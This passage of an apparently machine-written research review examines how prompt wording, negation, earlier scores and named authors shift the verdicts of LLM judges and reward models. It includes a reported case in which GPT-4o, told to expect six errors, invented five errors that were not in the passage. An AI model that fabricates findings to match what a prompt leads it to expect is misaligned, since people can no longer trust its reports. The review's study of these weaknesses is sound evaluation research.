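Judges also change their verdicts when neither version of the prompt contains a negation. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, wrote two prompts that asked which of two answers was better. One began by telling the model that it was an impartial judge, and the other asked it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator and added step-by-step instructions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared the same ten pairs of answers 20 times per prompt. Switching prompts changed which answer won most of the comparisons in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

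That result comes from only ten questions and two models from one company. Even if the 20 cases were independent, the result fits a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 47%. Yagubyan also chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, so some majorities could have changed by chance. The step-by-step instructions also changed more than just the wording. The rate for ordinary grading, where one answer is often clearly better, is probably lower.

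Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, ran a larger test with 25 judges, none of them from OpenAI, and 880 items. They reworded prompts, for example by asking whether a statement was "accurate" instead of "factually correct". Judges gave the same verdict less often after rewording than when the identical prompt was repeated. The difference was 5.7 points for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better response and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage.

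For coherence, which the judges scored from 1 to 5, the loss was 18.1 points. Much of this comes from the scale, since a judge with five options has more ways to change its answer. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell to 7.4 points. A yes-no question may therefore look more reliable than a score partly because it hides small changes, such as a drop in the judge's confidence that is too small to change its answer.

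The numbers on a scale also affect scores. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scales in five benchmarks, so that on a five-point scale 1 meant excellent instead of 5, then converted the scores back. They checked how often these matched the original scores, and how often a second run on the original scale did. In 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, reversing the scale reduced agreement more than repeating the prompt did. On a set of summaries, the extra loss was about 4 points for GPT-5.4, 17 for Gemma 4 31B and 25 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.4 and Gemma both gave the same score after the reversal about 81% of the time, but GPT-5.4 was less consistent than Gemma when the prompt was repeated, so the reversal accounted for less of its disagreement.

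### Negation in moral dilemmas

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models to agree or disagree with proposals about 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The proposal was either that he should rob the store or that he should not. Each model answered each wording 30 times.

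Four small open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, agreed with 24% of the "should" proposals and 23% of the "should not" proposals, so they mostly disagreed with both. The American commercial models agreed with 25% and 66%, and the Chinese ones with 37% and 79%, so their answers to the two wordings were much closer to opposites.

Elkins and Chun count disagreeing with "he should not rob the store" as endorsing the robbery, so they describe the result for the small models as a jump in endorsement from 24% to 77%. That overstates what the models meant, because someone can think an act permissible without thinking it right. Human coders read a sample of 198 responses and found that 39 of the 102 counted as endorsements were not endorsements. In 25 of those 39, the model's own reasoning opposed the act. The response format made the models give a verdict before their reasons, which may have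 encouraged hasty answers. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would be more consistent.

The researchers also tested LLM judges in place of the human coders. GPT-4o-mini never used the categories for uncertainty or refusal, and GPT-5-mini sorted every response into one of two categories. Automated grading therefore carries a separate risk that the judge will record an uncertain answer as a firm one, even when its instructions allow for uncertainty.

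### Whether a negation error is a framing effect

None of these experiments tests gain-loss framing. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this, and use "framing" to mean rephrasing a question with a negation. No published study appears to have tested gain-loss wording in a grading task. The nearest recent experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, is about advice. Malberg and colleagues' attribute-framing test asks for a rating, but as part of a management decision, not as a grade for an output. It would be easy to test this directly by having a judge score the same computer program after reading either that it passed 85 of 100 checks or that it failed 15.

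Contradictory verdicts still fit the general definition of a framing effect if the two questions are equivalent. "Is the text toxic?" and "Is the text non-toxic?" are about the same fact, so a judge that answers "yes" to both has changed its judgment with the wording. But the psychological effect occurs in people who understand both versions, whereas someone who overlooks the word "not" on a form has misread the question. Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded negated questions from their benchmark for this reason, calling them a test of comprehension.

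Misreading is the better explanation for small models. Llama 3.2 1B gave the same answer to both grammar questions 92% of the time, far more often than it would by guessing. Some models favor one answer, as Qwen2.5 3B does with "no", which has the same result as ignoring the negation. Reasoning helps, as one would expect if comprehension were the problem. In Elkins and Chun's experiment, which also included two more complicated wordings, Grok 4.1's largest swing between wordings was 47 points without reasoning and 20 points with it.

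Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a more general weakness in Qwen2.5 7B. When they reversed a criterion in a medical rubric, the judge reversed its verdict in only 17% of cases for one set of answers and 32% for another. When they kept the rubric and replaced a good answer with one written to violate it, the verdict changed in only 38% of cases. Since the judge also missed most changes in the answer itself, it has problems beyond negation, although another small model wrote the reversed rubrics and the answers, and some of them may have been faulty.

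Misreading explains GPT-5's contradictions less well. Its worst task was jailbreak detection, where the negative question uses "avoid" rather than "not". Hwang and colleagues print two of its contradictions, and in both GPT-5 understood the questions. In one, the response being judged described a video game that glorified violence against civilians. Asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, GPT-5 said "yes" and pointed to specific design elements. Asked whether it avoided such guidance, GPT-5 also said "yes", because the description was generic. The response was borderline, and the wording seems to have affected which of its features GPT-5 gave weight to. This resembles query theory's account of framing in people, in which the frame determines which reasons come to mind first. Two chosen examples can't show how common this is, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced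 its answer.

Llama 3.3 70B falls in between. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' test, rewording a factual question without negation changed its verdict in about 5% of cases. Adding "not" in Hwang and colleagues' truthfulness task produced contradictions in 15.5% of cases. Both tests drew on the same collection of questions, so negation probably adds errors beyond those from ordinary rewording. The comparison is rough because the model had to answer with a single word in one test and give a rationale first in the other.

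The direction of the errors only partly supports the idea that models have picked up a human bias. People tend to agree with whatever a survey question asserts, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect. Braun asked five models whether they agreed with a classification of a legal text and whether they disagreed with it, and concluded that in English the models lean towards answering "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing with the classification.

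Braun's own counts suggest instead that four open models lean towards "yes". Llama 3.3 70B said "yes" to 1,289 of the 3,394 "agree" questions and to 3,125 of the matching "disagree" questions. That is 65% overall, where a consistent model would say "yes" to half. The figure is 60% to 64% for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small and Gemma 2 27B, and 49% for GPT-4o. Braun reached the opposite result by comparing the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with the number of times a model rejected the classification in a neutral question. But answering "no" to "do you disagree?" means accepting the classification. The recalculated percentages match Hwang and colleagues' finding that Llama models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o slightly towards "no". Many of the open models in the two studies therefore lean towards "yes", as people do, but the OpenAI models and some of the Qwen models do not,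 so a bias absorbed from human writing can't be the whole explanation.

An engineer choosing a prompt benefits from knowing why the wording changes a judge's verdicts. If the judge misreads negations, asking only positive questions avoids the problem. If the wording changes the judge's threshold for borderline answers, asking only positive questions still leaves verdicts that another wording would reverse, and an engineer who tries only one wording will not see this.

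## Language models as judges: earlier scores and named authors

A judge's prompt often contains more than a question and a text. It may include the score from an earlier attempt when a writer resubmits a rejected answer, or the name of the person who wrote an essay or post. Either detail can change the verdict, however well the engineer has worded the question. The influence of an earlier score on a new one is a form of anchoring. Researchers first tested language models for anchoring with ordinary estimates.

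### Anchoring in plain estimates

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 62 questions from a forecasting game that other researchers had already used to study people. Players predict things like next Tuesday's Tesla share price or the temperature at a beer festival in Ottawa. Each prompt contained a hint, usually a relevant fact, and the two anchored versions added a low or a high number. The models answered every version 30 times. To measure the pull, Lou and Sun used the anchoring index, which psychologists introduced in 1995:

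anchoring index = (median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers were as far apart as the anchors. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the index was 20/55, or about 0.36. GPT-4 averaged about 0.45 on the forecasting questions, compared with 0.61 for people.

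The effect was strongest when the number was another player's forecast, such as "Tom from PTF's prediction: 60°F". On all 12 questions of this kind, all three models' answers moved towards the forecast. On two of them, GPT-4's average answers with each forecast differed by exactly as much as the forecasts themselves, so it had probably copied them. Telling GPT-4 and GPT-4o to ignore the forecast, reason step by step, start from general principles or reflect on their answers made little difference. Showing GPT-4 both forecasts together reduced the effect, provided they lay on either side of the answer it gave without them. On one question, it answered 68 with no forecast, about 76 or 61 when shown only one, even with step-by-step reasoning, and 68.5 when shown both.

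A fellow player's forecast may be worth following, so these results don't show how a number that carries no information affects a model's answers. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested relevant and irrelevant anchors separately. (This is a different group from the one behind CogBias.) They wrote 100 questions, mostly about obscure quantities that models were unlikely to have memorised. For 60 of them, they first asked the model whether the quantity was above or below a given number, then asked for an estimate. For the other 40, they began the prompt with an unrelated number, such as a slot machine stopping on 114, then asked for something like the weight of a pelican. They usually asked each version 100 times.

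For the first type of question, they used the anchoring index without its sign. They counted a question as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the difference between the high-anchor and low-anchor answers was statistically significant. For unrelated numbers, they used

relative error = average of |answer with the number − answer without it| / answer without it

and counted a question as anchored if the error was above 0.2 and the difference was significant. The table shows eight of the eleven models they tested.

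| Model | Average anchoring index | Anchored, above-or-below questions | Anchored, unrelated numbers | Anchored, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
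| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning on) | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The figures for unrelated numbers probably exaggerate the effect in small models. Relative error counts a change in any direction, including away from the anchor, and run-to-run variation alone can push it above 0.2. The significance test only partly guards against this, because with 100 pairs of answers even a small average difference can be significant. Design choices also matter in anchoring experiments generally, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this by setting out 2,430 ways of testing nine models for anchoring, with different roles, anchors, questions and rules for discarding outliers.

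To find where in the network the anchor acts, Huang and colleagues traced ten anchored questions through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model normally, then ran it again after adding noise to its encoding of key words in the prompt. Finally, they repeated the noisy run while restoring the original internal values for one word at one layer. They measured the importance of that word at that layer as

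recovery = D(normal, noisy) − D(normal, restored)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of output probabilities differ. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and the model's own first answer of "higher" or "lower" hardly mattered at all. Huang and colleagues therefore describe anchoring as shallow. But the influence of the number need not end in the early layers, since the model may by then have passed the information on to its encoding of later words.

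The two reasoning models had the lowest rates, although DeepSeek-R1's was only about two points lower than that of GPT-4o, a conversational model. Huang and colleagues think reasoning helps because it brings in other information that dilutes the anchor. In support, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often in its reasoning on questions where it was not anchored. Huang and colleagues also tried a prompt that made two conversational models set their own criteria before giving a final answer. This reduced the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, more than any other remedy did. The share for Qwen2.5 7B stayed at about 40% because the model became more sensitive to unrelated numbers.

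One likely reason reasoning doesn't remove the effect is that the researchers deliberately chose unfamiliar questions, which left the model with little besides the anchor to reason from. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gpt-oss-120B had a median anchoring index of 0 on well-known facts and 0.90 to 1.01 on invented quantities. People fall between these extremes, because an anchor still affects them when they partly know the answer. Confidence may matter more than knowledge. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and were swayed when they were unsure, whether or not they were right.

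### An earlier score in the judge's prompt

A judge that scores a story from 0 to 5 has no memorised answer to rely on. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether an earlier score affects such a judge. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of "competent but not exceptional" quality, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight models then scored every text against a rubric, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass.

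Each judge scored the same texts under three conditions. The first prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. The second added that the text was a revision. The third added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from 0 to just under 3.99. All the earlier scores were failing because the experiment imitates a system that sends back only rejected work. With 8 judges, 20 texts, 3 conditions, 4 temperature settings and 100 repetitions, the researchers made 192,000 calls and received 185,271 valid scores.

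The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Average change in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.91 |
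| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.19 |

All eight judges gave lower scores on average, and for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% interval for the change was entirely below zero. The increases in pass rate for the last two judges could be due to chance. Scores from two of the commercial models changed most. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was also affected. Llama 3.1 8B's scores barely changed, although it had shown anchoring on more than a third of Huang and colleagues' questions, so a test that asks for plain estimates is a poor guide to how a model will behave as a judge.

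The effect also depended on the task. Averaged over the eight judges, scores fell by 0.34 for factual answers, 0.32 for summaries and 0.28 for creative writing, but by only 0.05 for code reviews. The large drop for factual answers suggests that knowledge of the subject doesn't protect a judge. Even a judge that can correctly check an answer's facts has to use judgment to decide how many points it deserves.

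Scores also fell for texts that had room to rise, so the maximum score of 5 doesn't explain the result. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked separately at the 60 combinations of judge and text that averaged between 3 and 4.5 when no earlier score was shown. The score fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23.

### Whether the number itself matters

GPT-4.1 gave one creative-writing text an average score of 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score. The average probability that its score would begin with a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero, and changing the earlier score from 1.0 to 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9 made almost no further difference. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this a threshold-like response. Classic anchoring predicts instead that an earlier score of 1.0 will lower the judge's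 score more than a 3.9 will. GPT-4.1 may have been reacting to being told that the text had failed before, which was the same whatever the earlier score.

They chose this text because it showed a strong effect, and the pattern does not hold generally. Llama 3.2 3B partly reproduced it on selected texts, while the scores from the two larger Llama models hardly changed. On a summarization text, the size of the earlier score did affect GPT-4.1's new score. Each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27, so an earlier score of 3.9 led to a new score about 0.8 points higher than an earlier score of 1.0 did.

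Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies on the same summarization text. They told GPT-4.1 either to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring or to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

| Prompt | Score without earlier score | Score with earlier score | Change | Effect of one extra point in the earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | +0.27 |
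| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | +0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Step-by-step reasoning made the effect about 48% larger. The warning stopped the size of the earlier score from affecting GPT-4.1's judgments but did not reduce the total fall. An engineer who checked the warning by comparing high and low earlier scores would wrongly conclude that it worked.

The third condition added both an earlier score and an attempt number, so the experiment cannot show which of them lowered the scores. The attempt number could matter because a fourth attempt may look worse than a first. Keeping the attempt number but replacing the earlier score with an irrelevant figure would help to separate the two effects. Because every earlier score was a failing one, the experiment also cannot show whether a high earlier score would make judges more generous.

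### Labels in a working system

Kapetanovic and colleagues at the messaging company Infobip also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 samples from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. Human reviewers had labelled each sample as compliant, drifting or prohibited. The system's original classifier, Llama 3 8B, had been right on 219 samples and wrong on 222.

When GPT-4.1 judged the 222 errors without seeing the earlier label, it corrected 48 of them, or 21.6%. When the prompt described the task as a revision but omitted the label, it corrected 51. When the prompt included the classifier's wrong label, it corrected 25, or 11.3%. Compared with the first condition, including the label reduced the number of corrections by about 48% and the correction rate by 10.4 percentage points.

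The researchers attached a randomly chosen wrong label to each of the 219 samples that the classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these samples correctly without a label. With the wrong label in the prompt, it switched to that label on 17 of the 167, or 10.18%. Its accuracy on the 219 samples fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

The warning worked better here. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74.4% both with and without the wrong label, and it switched to the wrong label on 7 of the 163 samples it had judged correctly without one. With step-by-step reasoning, it switched on 20 of 149 such samples. The same warning can therefore work for a choice between three categories and fail for a score, although this comparison involves only one model and one scored text.

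### When a shift changes the outcome

A lower score doesn't always change a decision. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, examine what happens when an engineer replaces a judge with a newer version, and their model of a judge also applies here. They write the score of an item x as

score(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

where z(x) stands for the judge's assessments of the item on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w for the weight of each criterion, b for the judge's general leniency, and g for an increasing function that turns the result into a score. A change in b moves every item in the same direction and preserves their order. A change in the balance of the weights w can reverse the order of some items.

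In the simplest case, an earlier score lowers every new score by the same amount, δ. For two answers that would otherwise score s₁ and s₂,

(s₁ − δ) − (s₂ − δ) = s₁ − s₂

so the better answer stays ahead by the same margin. A pass mark does not move with the scores. With a pass mark of 4, an answer now passes only if s − δ ≥ 4, or s ≥ 4 + δ. Every answer that would have scored at least 4 but less than 4 + δ now fails, and the pass rate falls by the share of answers in that band. This is why the average change in score is a poor guide to the change in decisions. Gemma 2 9B lowered its scores by about a quarter as much as DeepSeek-R1 did, but its pass rate fell further, probably because more of its scores were just above 4.

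If the shift differs between answers, the ranking can change too. Suppose the first answer is better, so s₁ > s₂, but loses δ₁ while the second loses δ₂. The first answer falls behind when

δ₁ − δ₂ > s₁ − s₂

This can easily happen in a system that attaches earlier scores only to revised work. The table shows four answers, two of them revisions, and a shift of 0.4, which is close to the average shift for GPT-4.1.

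| Answer | Score with no earlier scores shown | All four lose 0.4 | Only the revisions lose 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first attempt | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| B, revision | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| C, first attempt | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| D, revision | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

When the judge sees no earlier scores, A, B and C pass. If every answer loses 0.4, the order stays the same but only A passes. If only the revisions lose 0.4, C overtakes B and passes while B fails, although B is the better answer.

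The task can have the same effect. Suppose a summary would score 4.3 and a code review 4.1. The average shifts for those tasks lower the summary to 3.98, which fails, and the code review to 4.05, which passes.

An earlier score also shifts some judges' ratings more evenly than others'. The intervals in Kapetanovic and colleagues' results reflect variation between texts, and their widths imply that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's shift varied by about one point between texts of the same kind, while GPT-4.1's varied by about a tenth of a point. An earlier score would therefore mostly make GPT-4.1 stricter, but it could substantially change how Claude ranks texts.

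An engineer can correct a uniform shift by adding δ back to each score or lowering the pass mark. Zhang and Yang point out that no adjustment based on the scores alone can undo a change of order, because two items that used to have the same score may now have different ones. Uniform shifts may be rare in practice. When Zhang and Yang replaced Qwen 3.5 with Qwen 3.6 as a judge of research proposals, the main change was a general increase in leniency. Even so, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, though some of that may be run-to-run variation.

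### The same text under different names

The supposed author of a text can also change a judge's verdict. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large) to write short statements of the right position on 24 contested topics, such as vaccine mandates and the war in Ukraine. The models produced 4,800 statements in total, and each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions. One condition named no author. The others credited the statement to an unspecified language model, to one of the four models by name, to a person of unstated nationality, or to a person from the United States, France or China.

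Average agreement was above 90% for every pair of writer and judge when no author was named. Crediting the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four judges. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest average fall, at 6.18 percentage points. Its agreement fell by 24.43 points on the three topics in international politics, compared with 14.22 for Grok 2 and 2.64 for o3-mini. Mistral's fall of 4.51 points on those topics was not statistically significant. Crediting a statement to an unspecified language model changed agreement by less than one point on average.

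Individual examples show much larger differences than the averages. DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Ukraine at 95% when "a person" had written it and 15% when "a person from China" had. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite this single case as though it were the general finding.

DeepSeek's stated reason for its low rating of the Ukraine statement was that the text departed from China's officially neutral position. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favor of universal healthcare fell from 95% to 0 when the prompt attributed the statement to an American, and its stated reason was similar. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models assume people share their government's views and then judge the text from that viewpoint. In effect, the judge rates how likely the author would be to write the text instead of how much it agrees with the text. This explanation fits these examples, but it relies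 on the reasons the models gave. Germani and Spitale also suggest that developers may have trained some models to follow official positions on sensitive subjects.

Naming an author adds a fact, so the versions are not equivalent frames. Sometimes that fact is relevant. A judge that can't check a claim about drug safety has reason to trust a pharmacologist more than a stranger. But an author's nationality has no bearing on whether a policy is right, and here the judge could read the whole argument.

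The effect also differs between topics, so it can change rankings as well as pass rates. When the supposed author was Chinese, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23.19 points for statements about Ukraine but rose by 1.17 points for statements about Gaza. A moderator that used such ratings to decide which posts to promote would favor some subjects over others depending on the posts' apparent authors. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a University of Zurich news article about the study, suggests running each evaluation twice, with and without the source.

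### When an earlier score is evidence

The random scores in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment contained no information about the texts, but a genuine earlier score can be useful. Suppose that a judge's own reading of a text and an earlier score of the same text are both right on average, with independent errors whose variances are σ² and τ². Standard statistics gives the most accurate combination as

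best estimate = (1 − k) × own reading + k × earlier score, where k = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

If the earlier score and the judge's own reading are equally reliable, k is 1/2, so a judge whose own reading is 4.4 should move to 3.7 on learning of an earlier 3.0. A random score is unrelated to the text's quality, so k should be 0 and the judge should stay at 4.4. In a revision system, k should fall between these values, because the earlier score belongs to a previous draft whose faults the writer may have fixed.

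Nobody told the judges that the earlier scores were random, so moving towards them was not necessarily irrational. Kapetanovic and colleagues claim only that the judgments were not independent. The design in Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) could separate sensible use of evidence from a pull towards any number, whatever its source. The prompt presents the same number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable reference source. Subtracting the anchoring index for the random number from the index for the reliable source measures how much the source affects the model's response. A judge that used earlier scores sensibly would have an index near 0 for the random number and a higher one for the reliable source.

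Some models follow a stated number even when the text contradicts it. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 passages and told them how many errors to expect. When the stated number rose by four, from two below the true count to two above it, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors. The rise was only about 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but both reported too few errors under every prompt. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it reported the same error and invented five more.

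Yang points out that the models may simply have been following instructions, since the prompt presented the number as a fact. This makes the result weaker evidence of anchoring, but the practical problem remains. In a follow-up with 83 passages, giving the models the true number raised their score for reporting the right count by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the accuracy of their corrections rose by only 0.04. Anyone who looked only at the counts would think the models had become much better at finding errors.

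Infobip's compliance data show how hard it can be to decide whether an earlier verdict helps. Without seeing any labels, GPT-4.1 judged 215 of the 441 samples correctly, slightly fewer than the original classifier's 219, so giving the classifier's labels some weight would have been reasonable. On the 222 samples the classifier got wrong, GPT-4.1 judged 48 correctly without the labels and 25 with them. On the other 219, it judged 167 correctly without the labels, but Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test it with them. If it had judged more than 190 of those 219 correctly with the labels, showing it the classifier's labels would have made it more accurate overall.

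Earlier scores can also help a judge when they belong to other texts. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a method that adds a scored example from the same category to the prompt, so that the judge applies the scale more consistently. The example's score shows how the scale is used, and a judge would be misusing it if it moved its own score towards the example's regardless of the new text's quality.

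Even a reliable earlier score causes trouble when the purpose of the second judgment is to check the first. Suppose an engineer averages two judges' scores, but the second judge has read the first score, p, and moved halfway towards it from its own reading, j. The average is

½p + ½(½p + ½j) = ¾p + ¼j

The first judge now has three times as much influence as the second, although the engineer meant to weight them equally. If the second judge never sees p, the engineer can combine the two scores afterwards and choose the weights.

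## Reward models and the wording of the prompt

An LLM judge follows an engineer's instructions, but a reward model usually receives only a user's prompt and a response, and returns a score. The wording that could affect the score is therefore mostly the user's. To build a reward model, developers start with a language model and add an output that produces a single number. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people to pick the better response in each pair, and train the model to score that response higher.

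The training relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, apply it to two responses, A and B, to a prompt x:

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Here r is the reward model's score. If A and B have equal scores, the predicted split is even. If A scores one point higher, people are predicted to choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, 95% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

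### Why some effects of wording cancel

The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Suppose that the wording of the prompt adds the same amount, c(x), to the score of every response. Then

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

and the prediction stays the same. A frame matters only if it raises or lowers some responses more than others. In this invented example, a user describes a choice between a safe option and a gamble, and each response recommends one of them.

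| Prompt | Score for recommending the safe option | Score for recommending the gamble | Difference | Predicted preference for the safe recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Loss wording lowers both scores by 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Loss wording lowers only the first score by 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 38% |

The same cancellation occurs when developers use the scores to train a chatbot. This stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raises the chatbot's expected score but penalises it for moving too far from the model it started as. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result, which in slightly different notation is

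new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities of all responses to x add up to 1. Adding c(x) to every score multiplies both the top and the bottom by e^(c(x)/λ), so nothing changes. An effect that does not cancel can grow, however. In the last row of the table, the loss wording moved the difference by 1.5 points. With λ = 1, that shift cuts the odds of the safe recommendation by a factor of about 4.5, and with λ = 0.5 by a factor of about 20.

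The constant does matter if an engineer compares scores across prompts, for example by keeping only the training examples that score above a pass mark.

### One-word answers to "best" and "worst"

The most direct evidence on prompt wording comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). They tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 models. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of text, and the vocabularies contain about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama. The researchers then repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

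To see how the scores varied with emotional tone, they used lists of words that psychologists have rated for sentiment, including one list rated on a scale from −5 to 5. For each model, they fitted one line to the positive words and another to the negative words. A steep line means a small difference in sentiment makes a large difference to the score.

| Prompt asks for | Steeper line, on average | Models showing this pattern |
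|---|---|---|
| The greatest thing | Positive words | 8 of 10 |
| The best thing | Positive words | 9 of 10 |
| The worst thing | Negative words | 5 of 10 |

The reversal under "worst" is much less consistent than the pattern under "best", since half of the models did not show it.

Christian and colleagues compare the result with an experiment in which people chose between two holidays. One had striking attractions and equally striking drawbacks, such as beautiful scenery and a long, expensive journey. The other was unremarkable in both respects. People tended to pick the first holiday both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. Asking about preference seems to draw attention to good features, and asking about cancelling seems to draw attention to bad ones.

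The parallel is only partial. With two holidays, cancelling one means keeping the other, so people who prefer and cancel the same holiday contradict themselves. But "best thing ever" and "worst thing ever" have different correct answers, and a reward model should score negative words higher for the second. The flatter lines may also be reasonable, because "regret" and "murder" are both wrong answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and a grader has little reason to rank one above the other. The experiment therefore shows that the prompt changes which distinctions the models make, but it doesn't test equivalent frames.

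### Why "worst" is not the inverse of "best"

If a reward model treated the two questions as opposites, a word's score for "worst" would fall by a point whenever its score for "best" rose by one. To see how the scores depart from this, it helps to split them into two parts:

score for "best" = a + v

score for "worst" = a − v

For each word, v measures how much better it fits "best" than "worst", and a measures how acceptable it is as an answer to either question. The questions would be exact opposites only if a were the same for every word. Christian and colleagues found that it varies widely. Many tokens scored badly for both questions, while a few scored well for both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a recently coined word for realising that strangers have lives as complex as one's own.

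When the researchers searched for the short answers that one small Gemma-based reward model scored lowest, "Jews" turned up for prompts about both the greatest thing ever and the worst thing ever. They suggest that training against harmful content has led reward models to give low scores to the names of some groups in any context.

Their 2026 follow-up, which used 27 positive and 27 negative prompts, points to the same conclusion. It did not repeat the sentiment analysis but compared how Llama-based and Gemma-based models ranked words for moral values. When the prompt turned negative, the difference between the two families reversed for words about care, as it would if the questions were opposites, but kept the same direction for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity.

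The 2025 paper also gives an example of a difference that cancels. For the small Gemma-based model, the highest-scoring answer of about three tokens that the search found scored 8.3 for "best" and 4.6 for "worst". A chatbot in training never chooses between answers to different prompts, so the lower scores for "worst" would not by themselves affect what it learns. The researchers also looked at longer answers but did not formally test framing on them.

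### Asking raters for the better or the worse response

Developers usually ask raters which response is better, not which is worse. Christian and colleagues suggest that if this wording draws attention to good features, the resulting reward models may distinguish well between good responses but poorly between bad ones, which is a weakness if they are meant to steer chatbots away from harm.

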